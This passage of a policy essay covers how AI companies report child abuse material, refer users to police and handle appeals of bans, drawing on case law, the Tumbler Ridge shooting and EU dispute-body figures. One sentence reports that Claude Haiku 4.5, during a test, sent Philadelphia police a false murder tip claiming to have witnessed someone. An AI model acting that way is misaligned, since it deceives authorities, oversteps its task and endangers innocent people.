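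Section 2258A doesn't require companies to monitor users or search their files, so scanning is voluntary. It also doesn't specify whether a classifier's flag counts as knowledge before a person has seen the image. If a flag doesn't count, a company has time to check the image before it must report.

The penalties push companies towards reporting doubtful cases. A service with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report. Before 2024 the maximum was $150,000, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Section 2258A sets no fine for a mistaken report. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit also read "apparent" broadly enough to include debatable images.

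The law requires much less when it comes to what a report contains. Companies can choose whether to include the user's email address, internet address or the image.

### From an upload to a detective

In the D.C. Circuit case *United States v. Johnson* (2026), software handled almost every step. In October 2020, Google's software matched videos in Stephen Johnson's online storage to known abuse material and sent NCMEC 19 reports listing about 220 files. No one at Google had opened any of them. NCMEC's computers added the results of an automated investigation and forwarded everything to a police task force, which passed the case to a detective in Washington. That December, the detective opened three or four of the videos and confirmed that they were abuse material.

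The software was right, and Johnson was sentenced to 90 months in prison. If it had been wrong, a police officer might have been the first person able to notice the mistake.

In 2025, 77% of reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A mistaken report may therefore reach police in a country where a suspect has few legal protections.

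### Known images, new images and prompts

| Evidence | What the software has found | How it could be wrong | Report before a person looks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash match | The same file as one on a list | Someone put a legal image on the list | Yes, if people have carefully verified the list |
| Near match | A file that resembles or partly contains a listed one | The matching part may be harmless | No |
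| Classifier flag on a new image | Features that suggest abuse | A medical photo, or an adult who looks young | No |
| Flagged text or prompt | Words that suggest abuse or an attempt to create images of it | Fiction, or a survivor's account | No |

An exact hash match is very strong evidence that two files are the same. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) cites estimates of the chance that two different files share a hash, ranging from under one in a billion to about one in nine quintillion. But these figures don't measure whether the original image was illegal, which a person had to decide when adding it to the list.

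NCMEC says its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding it to the list it shares with companies. The list had more than 12.1 million entries at the end of 2025. If one entry in 100,000 were wrong, the list would contain about 121 legal files, and each could lead to a report on everyone who stored a copy.

William Lawshe, a Verizon customer, says something like this happened to him. According to *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog, he had stored legal adult pornography online, and two of the images matched entries on a list, one tagged "apparent" and the other "unconfirmed". Verizon's storage contractor, Synchronoss, reported both without a person checking them, and police arrested him. He alleges that the second report falsely said Synchronoss had viewed the whole image, and that anyone who looked would have seen an adult.

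A court allowed his lawsuit to proceed, which doesn't mean it found his allegations true. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Verizon replied that NCMEC doesn't tell it which images are unconfirmed, and that the ruling could discourage companies from reporting. If Verizon is right that it isn't told, that is a reason to start telling companies which images are unconfirmed. A match to an "unconfirmed" image shouldn't lead to an automatic report.

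Near matches are useful because people crop and re-edit abuse videos to avoid detection. The software in Johnson's case could flag a video if any part matched, even if the rest was innocent. A person should check such a match, since it doesn't show that the whole file is the same as the original.

A classifier's result is not based on an earlier human judgement of the image. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends classifiers for finding new material and describes one from Google that prioritises images for review. This is a sensible use because reviewers can then see the most likely cases first.

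*The New York Times* reported in 2022 on two fathers whom Google had flagged over medical photographs. One, in San Francisco, had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google closed his account, and he lost his email, photos and phone number. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. Police also cleared the other father, in Houston.

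Human review didn't prevent this mistake. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the San Francisco photographs. The reviewers needed to know that a nurse had asked for the photographs, which the images couldn't show. A company can't easily ask the parent for an explanation before reporting, as it could before a ban, because a real abuser might use the warning to destroy evidence or threaten the child. A reviewer should therefore check the surrounding messages for an innocent explanation before reporting.

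Since 2022, the fines for failing to report have risen and the list of reportable offences has grown, so companies have more reason to report an ambiguous photograph. Parents also have a new reason to upload such photographs, because they can ask a chatbot about a child's rash. OpenAI's classifier scans uploads, so the company needs reviewers who can recognise a parent seeking medical advice.

Prompts are even harder to judge automatically. Suppose Mara's next chapter describes the abuse her engineer suffered as a boy. Written fiction isn't child pornography under the federal definition, which covers visual depictions. But someone who asks a chatbot for an abuse image may be attempting a crime, and OpenAI reports such requests as well as uploads. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to clarify when an attempt is illegal, so a company can't expect a classifier to decide that.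 A person should read the conversation before the company reports anyone for words alone.

### Why more reports don't mean better reports

The numbers from both companies have risen sharply.

| Company and period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | Not given | 613 |
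| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Not given | 5,005 |

The newest figures, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, show that OpenAI's reports rose by 69% in a year. The number of items Anthropic reported rose eightfold in six months. These increases could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or more mistakes. Anthropic's description of its methods also changed. In August 2025 it mentioned only hash matching, but by January 2026 it had added classifiers, which can also find new material.

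The figures don't count people, either. OpenAI says that it may send several reports about one user or one file, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports. Neither company publishes how many of the reported users had broken the law, which is needed to calculate precision. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its totals don't measure how common these crimes are or how many children have suffered abuse.

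The total number of reports can be a misleading measure of how much abuse material people make with AI. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but just over 7,000 involved users generating or possessing AI-made material. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million after finding suspected material in data for training AI models, and those reports contained nothing the police could act on. About 133,000 others didn't explain how anyone had used AI, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

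A researcher at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society complained that the public, lawmakers and researchers had long misunderstood the total. The misunderstanding might have lasted longer if Bloomberg hadn't investigated Amazon's numbers.

### Can police open a file nobody has viewed?

Human review at the company can also affect whether a prosecution succeeds. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but it doesn't bind private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Supreme Court held that a federal agent could then look at the powder without a warrant, because he learned nothing the employees hadn't already discovered.

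Federal appeals courts, each covering a different region, disagree about whether a hash match is like opening that parcel. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) and the Eleventh in *Brillhart* (July 2026) held that police could open a matching file without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Second in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth in *Lowers* held that police needed a warrant.

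The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that someone at Google had already examined an identical file. A computer comparing hashes is also less likely to confuse two images than a person comparing them by eye. The courts on the other side compare a file to a sealed envelope, and say that opening one person's copy doesn't remove another person's privacy in theirs. The police may also learn something new by opening the file. The Second Circuit noted that Google apparently doesn't keep the original image, so Google couldn't describe the picture in its report.

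The Eleventh Circuit's argument about exact copies is strong, but it doesn't cover everything companies report. In *Lowers*, Google's system looked for "exact or very similar" images, and the Fourth Circuit had no evidence of how often the system was wrong. The D.C. Circuit left open whether an inexact match is enough, and it knew of no court that had accepted one. The Eleventh Circuit didn't decide whether a private search needs any human involvement. Police would have the most difficulty justifying a search without a warrant when a classifier flags a new image, because nobody at the company has seen the image or an earlier copy.

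Police can often solve the problem by getting a warrant, and the Second Circuit thought a hash match might well be enough evidence for one. It would be harder to get a warrant based on a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong. A judge may also refuse a warrant as unnecessary. This happened in Johnson's case after a prosecutor told the detective to ask for one, and Johnson then spent years arguing that the police should have had a warrant.

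Johnson and Lowers lost their appeals because the courts found other reasons to allow the evidence, but the Ninth Circuit threw out Wilson's conviction.

A company can avoid most of this argument by having an employee open the file and say so in the report. NCMEC can't easily open the file instead, because the Tenth Circuit ruled in 2016 that NCMEC conducted a government search when it opened an unviewed email.

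The employee doesn't need to open every file. Lowers had uploaded 156 files, and a Google reviewer had opened 31 of them and found apparent abuse material in each. The detective could have used those 31 to seek a warrant for the rest. Instead, she opened at least three files that nobody had viewed, which the Fourth Circuit found unconstitutional.

### Reports the police can't use

In 2024 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that police were overwhelmed by CyberTipline reports and struggled to tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated more than 53,000 of them as urgent, about one in 400.

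More than 10% of companies' reports that year didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. At some companies, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies and X.AI, which makes the Grok chatbot, the share was more than half. NCMEC says Amazon and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026, which suggests the problem was partly carelessness.

Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Chuck Grassley is investigating eight technology companies over inadequate reports, according to ThreatCluster. Congress could help by requiring companies to include the basic facts they already hold. An AI company usually has the user's email address and the upload time, and software can quickly add both to a report.

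Poor information about location can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. NCMEC first sent the Lowers report to the wrong county, where it sat for about half a year. Police later searched a house in Chesapeake, Virginia, where a couple lived with children aged 8 and 13. They seized ten devices and found nothing illegal on them. Google's report was correct, but the couple's 21-year-old son, who had uploaded the files, had since moved out.

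OpenAI has offered vetted investigators a free classifier that separates real abuse images from AI-generated ones, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026). This could help them find real children sooner. But the classifier could also do terrible harm if it labelled a photograph of a real child as AI-generated and an investigator set the photograph aside. Investigators should therefore use the label to decide which images to review first, not to close a case.

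### When a person should look first

The best argument for automatic reporting is that a child may be suffering abuse while a report waits for a reviewer. Automation also spares employees from seeing the same images repeatedly, and spares victims from having another stranger see images of their abuse. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times.

These benefits are greatest for known images, where another review adds the least to accuracy. A new image is more likely to show abuse that is still going on, so reporting it is more urgent, but the software is also more likely to be wrong about it. Companies should review new images first and use the time saved on exact matches to do so quickly.

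The number of reports doesn't justify an AI company skipping that check. OpenAI sent about 700 a day in the first half of 2026. At five minutes each, eight or nine people working seven hours a day could review them all. If nine in ten flags were harmless, the company would need about 83 people to review every flag, which a business of its size could still afford. Google sent 547,875 reports in 2020, so it has more to review, but exact matches could greatly reduce its reviewers' work.

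A company should let software report exact matches to carefully verified lists, and have a person check everything else before reporting it. Even for exact matches, someone should open at least one file when a reviewer is available, because that makes the report more useful to the police. If a message suggests that a child is in immediate danger and nobody is available to review it, the company should send the report anyway, mark it as unreviewed and have someone check it as soon as possible. If the reviewer finds a mistake, the company should tell NCMEC and the police immediately, before they act on the report.

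## Can referrals to the police be automatic?

A US company must report child sexual abuse material it knows about, but the law generally lets it decide whether to tell the police that a user may be about to kill someone. Companies therefore write their own rules for referrals, and OpenAI has had to loosen its rules once.

### What US law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing what those messages say. One exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), lets a company give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. A neighbouring provision does the same for names and other account records, and the police don't need a warrant in either case.

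The company has to believe there is an emergency, even if it turns out to be wrong, and this is a problem for fully automated referrals. If a company knew that fewer than one in 100 of its violence flags were correct, and its software referred every flagged user anyway, it could hardly claim to have believed that each case was an emergency. Far more accurate software would make the claim easier to defend.

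It isn't settled whether the Act covers chatbots. Mara's messages go to the company's own software, so the company could argue that it is the recipient and can share them. OpenAI (2026) applies nearly the same test anyway in its policy on government requests for data, and adds that the data must be necessary to prevent the harm. Anthropic's privacy policy is broader. It allows disclosure to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property", according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). A threat to burn down an empty warehouse could meet that standard but not the one in § 2702(b)(8).

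American law doesn't generally require anyone to warn a stranger about someone else's plans. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they know, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous.

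That duty depends on the relationship between therapist and patient, which an AI company doesn't have with its users, even though some of them use chatbots for therapy. The case is also a reason not to expect too much from referrals. The therapist alerted the campus police, but they let the patient go after questioning him because he seemed rational, and he later killed Tarasoff.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

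In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence, according to AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats*, a summary of press coverage. Staff then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but didn't refer it.

*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that some employees had seen the conversations as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the Canadian police, but that the company's leaders decided against it.

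The user also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. In February 2026 the user killed eight people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then reported the account to the police.

On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not referred the account to the police. Reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral at the time. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the same account today, it would refer it under the revised criteria.

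Under the revised criteria, an imminent and credible risk is enough for a referral, even if the user never spells out a plan. Reviewers who once looked for a plan in the conversation now have to predict what the user will do, often from very little information.

The old test was also a poor way to tell attackers from novelists. Mara's message mentions a target and a time because thrillers need those details, while a real attacker may never type them. The new test could catch more attackers, but it would still flag Mara and would start flagging people who have only written something dark and vague.

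O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it had apparently begun changing them before the shooting. She didn't mention reviewing accounts it had already banned for violence. Such a review might have found the June account while there was still time to refer it. A company that loosens its referral criteria should also apply the new ones to its recent bans, starting with those that reviewers had argued about.

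Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Police had reportedly been to the family's home before over mental health concerns, so the chats might have meant more to them than to OpenAI. But the reviewers in June 2025 presumably saw many alarming accounts, most of which probably never led to violence, so the right one was harder to pick out then than it is after the shooting.

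Families of victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that it knew enough to warn the police. In an American court, they would have to show that the company had a duty to warn and that a warning would have made a difference. Florida has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, and prosecutors have subpoenaed its policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting possible crimes, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Whatever the merits of these cases, they give companies a strong reason to refer people to the police when in doubt.

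### What the referrals have led to

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company didn't say which countries were involved, how many people the police arrested or charged, or how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters.

OpenAI volunteers data to the police in emergencies much more often than the police ask for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter. If that rate held over the summer, OpenAI volunteered data roughly 14 times for each emergency request it received. OpenAI's decisions about when to volunteer data therefore matter more than its rules for answering the police.

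OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and has linked to news reports about two cases. One appears to be that of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida. Over about two months, Zhou wrote to ChatGPT about kidnapping, raping and killing his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the local sheriff's office. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that detectives then found details in the chats that matched anonymous messages the woman had received and kept.

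Zhou pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld a formal conviction and imposed eight years of probation, including two with an ankle monitor. The plea establishes that Zhou stalked and threatened the woman, but not that he would have killed her. His lawyer says he owned no guns, although Zhou had told ChatGPT that he had bought weapons. Still, this looks like a good referral, because the woman was already receiving threats and the police could check the chats against evidence that didn't come from OpenAI.

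The second case is much less certain. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Rijo takes this account from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC, so some details may have changed. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child. If it is false, the referral put a father in jail for 54 days and then separated him from his son, and OpenAI is using his case to advertise its success.

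The farmer's lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The same thing happened in Zhou's case, according to *The Palm Beach Post*, quoted in Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. A company should send both sides of the conversation, because the replies can be important evidence. If a chatbot had told Mara that the engineer's plan would make a tense end to chapter twelve, a detective who read that reply would quickly see that the plan was fiction. The replies can also show whether the chatbot suggested an idea that the user then repeated.

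Anthropic makes referrals too. In September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages and a human review team reported them, according to Constantin's description of the arrest report. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary".

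Her explanation could matter legally. The Florida law covers written threats of a mass shooting that a person sends or posts in a way that lets someone else view them. She may not have expected anybody to read her messages, but Anthropic's reviewers could and did. A court would have to decide whether a person can make a threat by confiding in software that occasionally shows a conversation to staff. Zhou's case didn't depend on this question in the same way, because he had also been messaging the victim.

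Anthropic has also been involved in police cases in San Francisco and South Korea. Neither it nor OpenAI publishes outcome rates for referrals, and a handful of news stories can't replace them, because the press reports arrests but usually not police visits to people who turn out to be harmless, such as a novelist. OpenAI has published nothing that rules out either 90% or 14% of its 200 referrals being justified. At 90%, police visited about 20 people without good reason that summer. At 14%, the rate in the invented example of a classifier followed by a reviewer, they visited about 170.

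### Should the law require referrals?

OpenAI set both its old threshold and its new one, and it could change the threshold again at any time. Its promises to Canada, which include direct contacts with the Canadian police, are voluntary. Another company could refer nobody. The best reason for a legal duty to report is that whether someone is referred shouldn't depend on which chatbot they use, because a referral may save a life or send armed officers to an innocent person's home.

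In Canada the dispute has become tied to Bill C-34. Supporters of a duty to report include Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes, who work on technology policy at McGill University. Critics include the law professor Michael Geist and civil-liberties groups.

A legal duty to report users could produce too many reports. If the law punishes a company for failing to report a killer but not for reporting a novelist, the company will report the novelist. The penalties for failing to report child abuse material already create this incentive, but a company can at least check an image against a list of known abuse images, and there is no similar list of murder plans.

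People may also stop confiding in chatbots. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before telling any person, and a calm reply that suggests seeing a doctor could do a lot of good. The sheriff in the Florida case said that users "are never truly anonymous". That warning may deter a few threats, but it will also deter some of the people who most need to talk.

American judges disagreed 50 years ago about whether therapists should have to warn potential victims. In his dissent in *Tarasoff*, Justice Clark warned that patients would avoid treatment or hold back, and that violence might increase as a result. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, provides some evidence that he was right. It compared US states over time and estimated that laws requiring such warnings had raised homicides by about 5%. This is only one study, and its findings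 about therapists may not apply to chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that a duty to report would save lives.

The users who leave may also be the ones referrals are meant to catch. Anyone seriously planning an attack can run an openly available model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation. If half of the planners did this and everyone else stayed, the company would flag almost as many innocent people as before but half as many real planners, so its precision would fall by nearly half.

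In the United States, a law that forced companies to search conversations for threats would also raise a constitutional problem. Defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf without a warrant, and courts might exclude the evidence. The federal law on child abuse material reduces this risk by requiring companies to report the material they find, but not to search for it.

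A narrow duty to report would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only once a trained person at the company had concluded that someone faced an imminent and credible risk of death or serious injury. An automated flag wouldn't trigger it, and companies wouldn't be fined for honestly misjudging a risk, whether they reported a harmless user or missed a real threat. Few people would defend staying silent once a reviewer had reached that conclusion, so the duty would mostly stop companies from keeping quiet for commercial reasons.

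It might have changed nothing in the Tumbler Ridge case, however, because OpenAI concluded that the account didn't meet its threshold. It would also give a careless company a reason to employ no reviewers, since without them it would never reach a conclusion. A legislature could also require a review process, but in the United States that would bring back the constitutional problem. Voluntary referrals, with published figures on their outcomes, seem a better place to start, because nobody yet knows whether more referrals would do more good than harm.

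### When minutes matter

Suppose a user types that he is in a school car park with a rifle and is going in now. A reviewer who opens the message an hour later will be too late to help. Software could send the user's name and location to the police within seconds, which is a strong argument for automatic referral in cases like this.

The publicly known cases moved much more slowly.

| Case | How long the company or police had |
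|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | About eight months between the ban and the killings |
| Zhou | About two months of messages before the arrest |
| Brazilian farmer | About two months of alleged discussions |
| Florida sheriff's office | Four days from the first message to the charge |

An automatic referral wouldn't have achieved much in any of these cases that a person working the same day couldn't. In Tumbler Ridge, the software worked, and people then made the decision that OpenAI says it would now make differently. The table is biased toward slower cases, though. If someone attacked ten minutes after typing a threat, no company could have referred them in time, so the case would never appear in a list of successful referrals. Such cases surely exist, and companies should plan for them.

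Automatic referrals would handle even those cases badly. At the precision in the earlier example, the police would receive about 111 innocent people for each real planner. If two officers spent an hour on each of the 100,000 false referrals, that would take 200,000 hours of police time. Software could refer the man in the car park within seconds, but his case would join the same queue, and officers who had already visited dozens of novelists and bored teenagers might doubt the referral and respond slowly.

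A company could automate referrals for only the most explicit messages, which would reduce the number of referrals. It wouldn't necessarily make them much more accurate, because people also write explicit threats with a place and a time in fiction and role-play. Someone who wanted to harm an enemy could also get into that person's account and type such a threat.

False alarms about armed people are dangerous. In December 2017 a hoax caller told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. Officers surrounded the address he gave, and one shot Andrew Finch, an unarmed 28-year-old who had come to the door and had nothing to do with the dispute behind the call. An automatic referral could create the same situation without malice, because officers would arrive expecting a gunman, possibly at an address the user had left a year earlier.

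Software can also accuse someone without being asked. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, claiming to have seen someone matching a description.

A company also can't take a referral back. Zhou's messages passed from OpenAI to the FBI to a sheriff's office, and the farmer's went from the FBI to a ministry in another country. If OpenAI discovered an hour later that a conversation was fiction, its correction would have to pass through the same agencies to reach officers who might already be at the door. Even then, the police may keep the original report in their files, and a neighbour who saw the arrest won't receive the correction.

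The easiest delay for companies to remove is the one before the referral. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that "cannot keep up" with disturbing messages. Software should move the most urgent ones to the front of the queue and wake someone if necessary. It can also identify which police force covers the user's location and prepare the file, so the reviewer only has to read and decide.

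This wouldn't cost much. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes about five people working 35 hours a week, plus cover for holidays. OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter come to about two a day. If reviewers had to read 50 urgent cases to find each referral, at ten minutes a case, the work would take about 18 staff hours a day. Urgent messages don't arrive at even intervals, so the company would want several people on duty at once, which it could easily afford.

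The reviewer should have to write down why the case justifies a referral. OpenAI's policy on emergency data requests is a good model. It requires the police to name the officer responsible, describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for the usual legal process and say how the data would help. OpenAI should answer the same questions when it contacts the police. It should also tell them what it doesn't know, for example that nothing confirms the user has a weapon or that earlier chats mention a novel. Officers who read that might telephone Mara before coming to her door with guns drawn.

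Software shouldn't send referrals to the police, even when the danger seems to be minutes away. In that case, one trained person should be able to make the referral alone, with a colleague checking it immediately afterwards. When there are hours or days, as there were in all four cases in the table, a second person should read the conversation before anything goes to the police. If a company can't get a person to look at an urgent message within a few minutes, it should hire more reviewers.

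## What appeal and what audit does each kind of sanction need?

The company's own appeal form is usually the only practical way for a wrongly banned user to get the account back. On their help pages, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a deadline for answering appeals.

### Appeals as the companies run them

OpenAI's help page about deactivated accounts has a web form for users who can't open the appeal link in their ban email. Users provide their user ID, their organisation ID and any relevant context. OpenAI says its team will then "respond as promptly as possible", which suggests that a person handles the appeal but doesn't rule out software.

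Anthropic has a different appeal route for each sanction. Banned users can fill in the form, members of an organisation on hold can click "Request a review", and anyone who gets a warning can dispute it by email. The email route is useful because warnings can lead to a ban, and Mara could clear her record before she loses anything. A developer with an app built on Claude would find it harder to dispute a warning, because Anthropic links developers' warnings to violations across the whole account, and a developer with 5,000 customers may not know which of them committed the violations.

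Anthropic's page also has a notice that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch. A launch is a bad time for appeals to slow down, since new models often come with new classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers blocked far too many biology questions in its first weeks.

Several users on OpenAI's forum say that software answered their appeals. Nobody outside the company can verify these accounts, and people whose appeals succeeded have little reason to post. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl reported being suspended on 25 June 2026, four days after renewing a subscription, and receiving an automated reply to every appeal. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe, who recruits security staff, reported pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT that contained phrases such as "exploit development". OpenAI banned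 the account for cyber abuse, then rejected the appeal with a form letter that ruled out any further appeal. If this is true, the recruiter had a good explanation and job postings to support it, but nobody to show them to. In both cases, an OpenAI employee followed up after the user complained in public.

OpenAI has admitted that a fault wrongly suspended some users' accounts on 5 June 2026. The company restored the accounts and closed the incident in under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices.

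Some users say that appealing didn't get them that far. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an employee said that OpenAI might have processed one user's appeal before the fix, and that an account still suspended probably needed an individual review. In *Account Deactivated*, an employee advised a user to appeal again, and the user replied that the system wouldn't allow it. In another thread with the same title, the user reported winning an appeal but never getting the account back.

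Google has had similar complaints. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user of its coding tool Antigravity expected access back within 24 to 72 hours of appealing, and so had a deadline to cite when still waiting after 90 hours.

### Do explanations and appeals change anything?

An appeal process can fail to convince users that a decision was fair. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several appeal designs in a large online experiment, described in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). None of the designs made a moderation decision seem fairer than having no appeal, and none made the system seem more accountable or trustworthy or gave people a greater sense of control. Many participants used their appeals to attack the whole system, including its inconsistency and its use of automation.

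The experiment measured how people felt, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct mistakes. It does mean a company can't judge its appeals by asking users whether they feel better. Someone who loses a fair appeal may be furious, and a polite form letter might satisfy someone who should have won.

The evidence for explanations is more encouraging. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, so moderators may have saved their explanations for users who seemed willing to learn. Still, it suggests that software can write the notice for a minor sanction, and automating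 these notices costs almost nothing.

Tom Tyler and colleagues found a similar pattern on Facebook in *Social media governance* (2021). Users who felt the company had treated them fairly after a violation were less likely to break the rules again. Fair treatment may have improved their behaviour, or people who tend to follow rules may also tend to think the rules are fair.

### What Europe's dispute bodies found

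The independent dispute bodies certified under the EU's Digital Services Act publish figures on their decisions. These figures are the best recent evidence of what outside review achieves, but they are easy to misread.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. About 88% favoured the user, but 7,378 of those were default decisions, made because the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases it could examine.

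The difference is much greater for suspended accounts. The centre examined the content in fewer than 150 account cases and overturned the suspension in 35% of them. Its totals also imply roughly 5,000 default decisions about accounts, and counting those as proven mistakes would put the share of wrongful suspensions at about 98%.

Even 35% isn't the error rate for suspensions, because only some suspended users complained, and platforms may have found it easier to produce evidence in their stronger cases. The figure also ranges from 25% for TikTok to 45% for Facebook, with only 56 cases from each.

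Defaults now make up a larger share of the decisions that favour users. The share was about two-thirds when RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, covered the centre's first report in October 2025. By March 2026 it was 81%, after the centre had begun accepting disputes about suspended accounts.

A default decision still reflects badly on the platform, because a company that can't show anyone the post behind a ban can't justify the ban. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes couldn't find the content, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. When an AI company imposes a sanction, it should therefore save the conversation it relied on. If Mara later asked an outsider to review her ban, she could agree to let that person read the saved conversation.

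The same problem affects the figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those it reviewed on their merits. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, 66% of its decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. Some of the researchers work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms need it.

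Winning often makes no practical difference because the decisions aren't binding. By one of Eder and colleagues' measures, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% against Meta. The process is also slow, averaging 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe.

Before ruling on a complaint, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. In 35.8% of its completed cases, the complaint succeeded at this stage. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Asking an AI company to reconsider takes little effort, so this step is probably the part of the system most worth copying.

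Companies resolve far more disputes internally. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users contested internally over two years. That is about three times the share of appeals that recently succeeded at Anthropic. The difference is weak evidence of which companies make more mistakes, because a user contesting a deleted holiday photo is very different from a spammer trying to recover a bulk account.

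### Why appeals can't repair a system

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks lawmakers pay too much attention to individual appeals. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that they picture moderation as a series of separate rulings, to be reviewed afterwards as an appeals court would. Most of the important choices come earlier, when a company words its rules, sets a classifier's threshold and decides how many reviewers to hire. One such choice can affect millions of users, while an appeal corrects the result for one. Douek would rather require companies to plan and report on the whole system, and to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying.

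The events of 5 June support her. Once OpenAI found the fault, one repair restored the wrongly suspended accounts, including those of people who hadn't appealed. Thousands of separate appeals would have been slower, and reviewers who didn't know about the fault might have rejected them. In Robodebt, by contrast, tribunals corrected individual debts for years while the department kept using the method that had produced them.

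But a company that only ran audits would leave most wronged users without a remedy. If an audit checked 300 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans from the first half of 2026, Mara's ban would have a one in 38,000 chance of being included. The audit might show that 0.5% of bans were wrong without identifying hers. The user who won an appeal and still couldn't log in also needed a person to fix their individual case.

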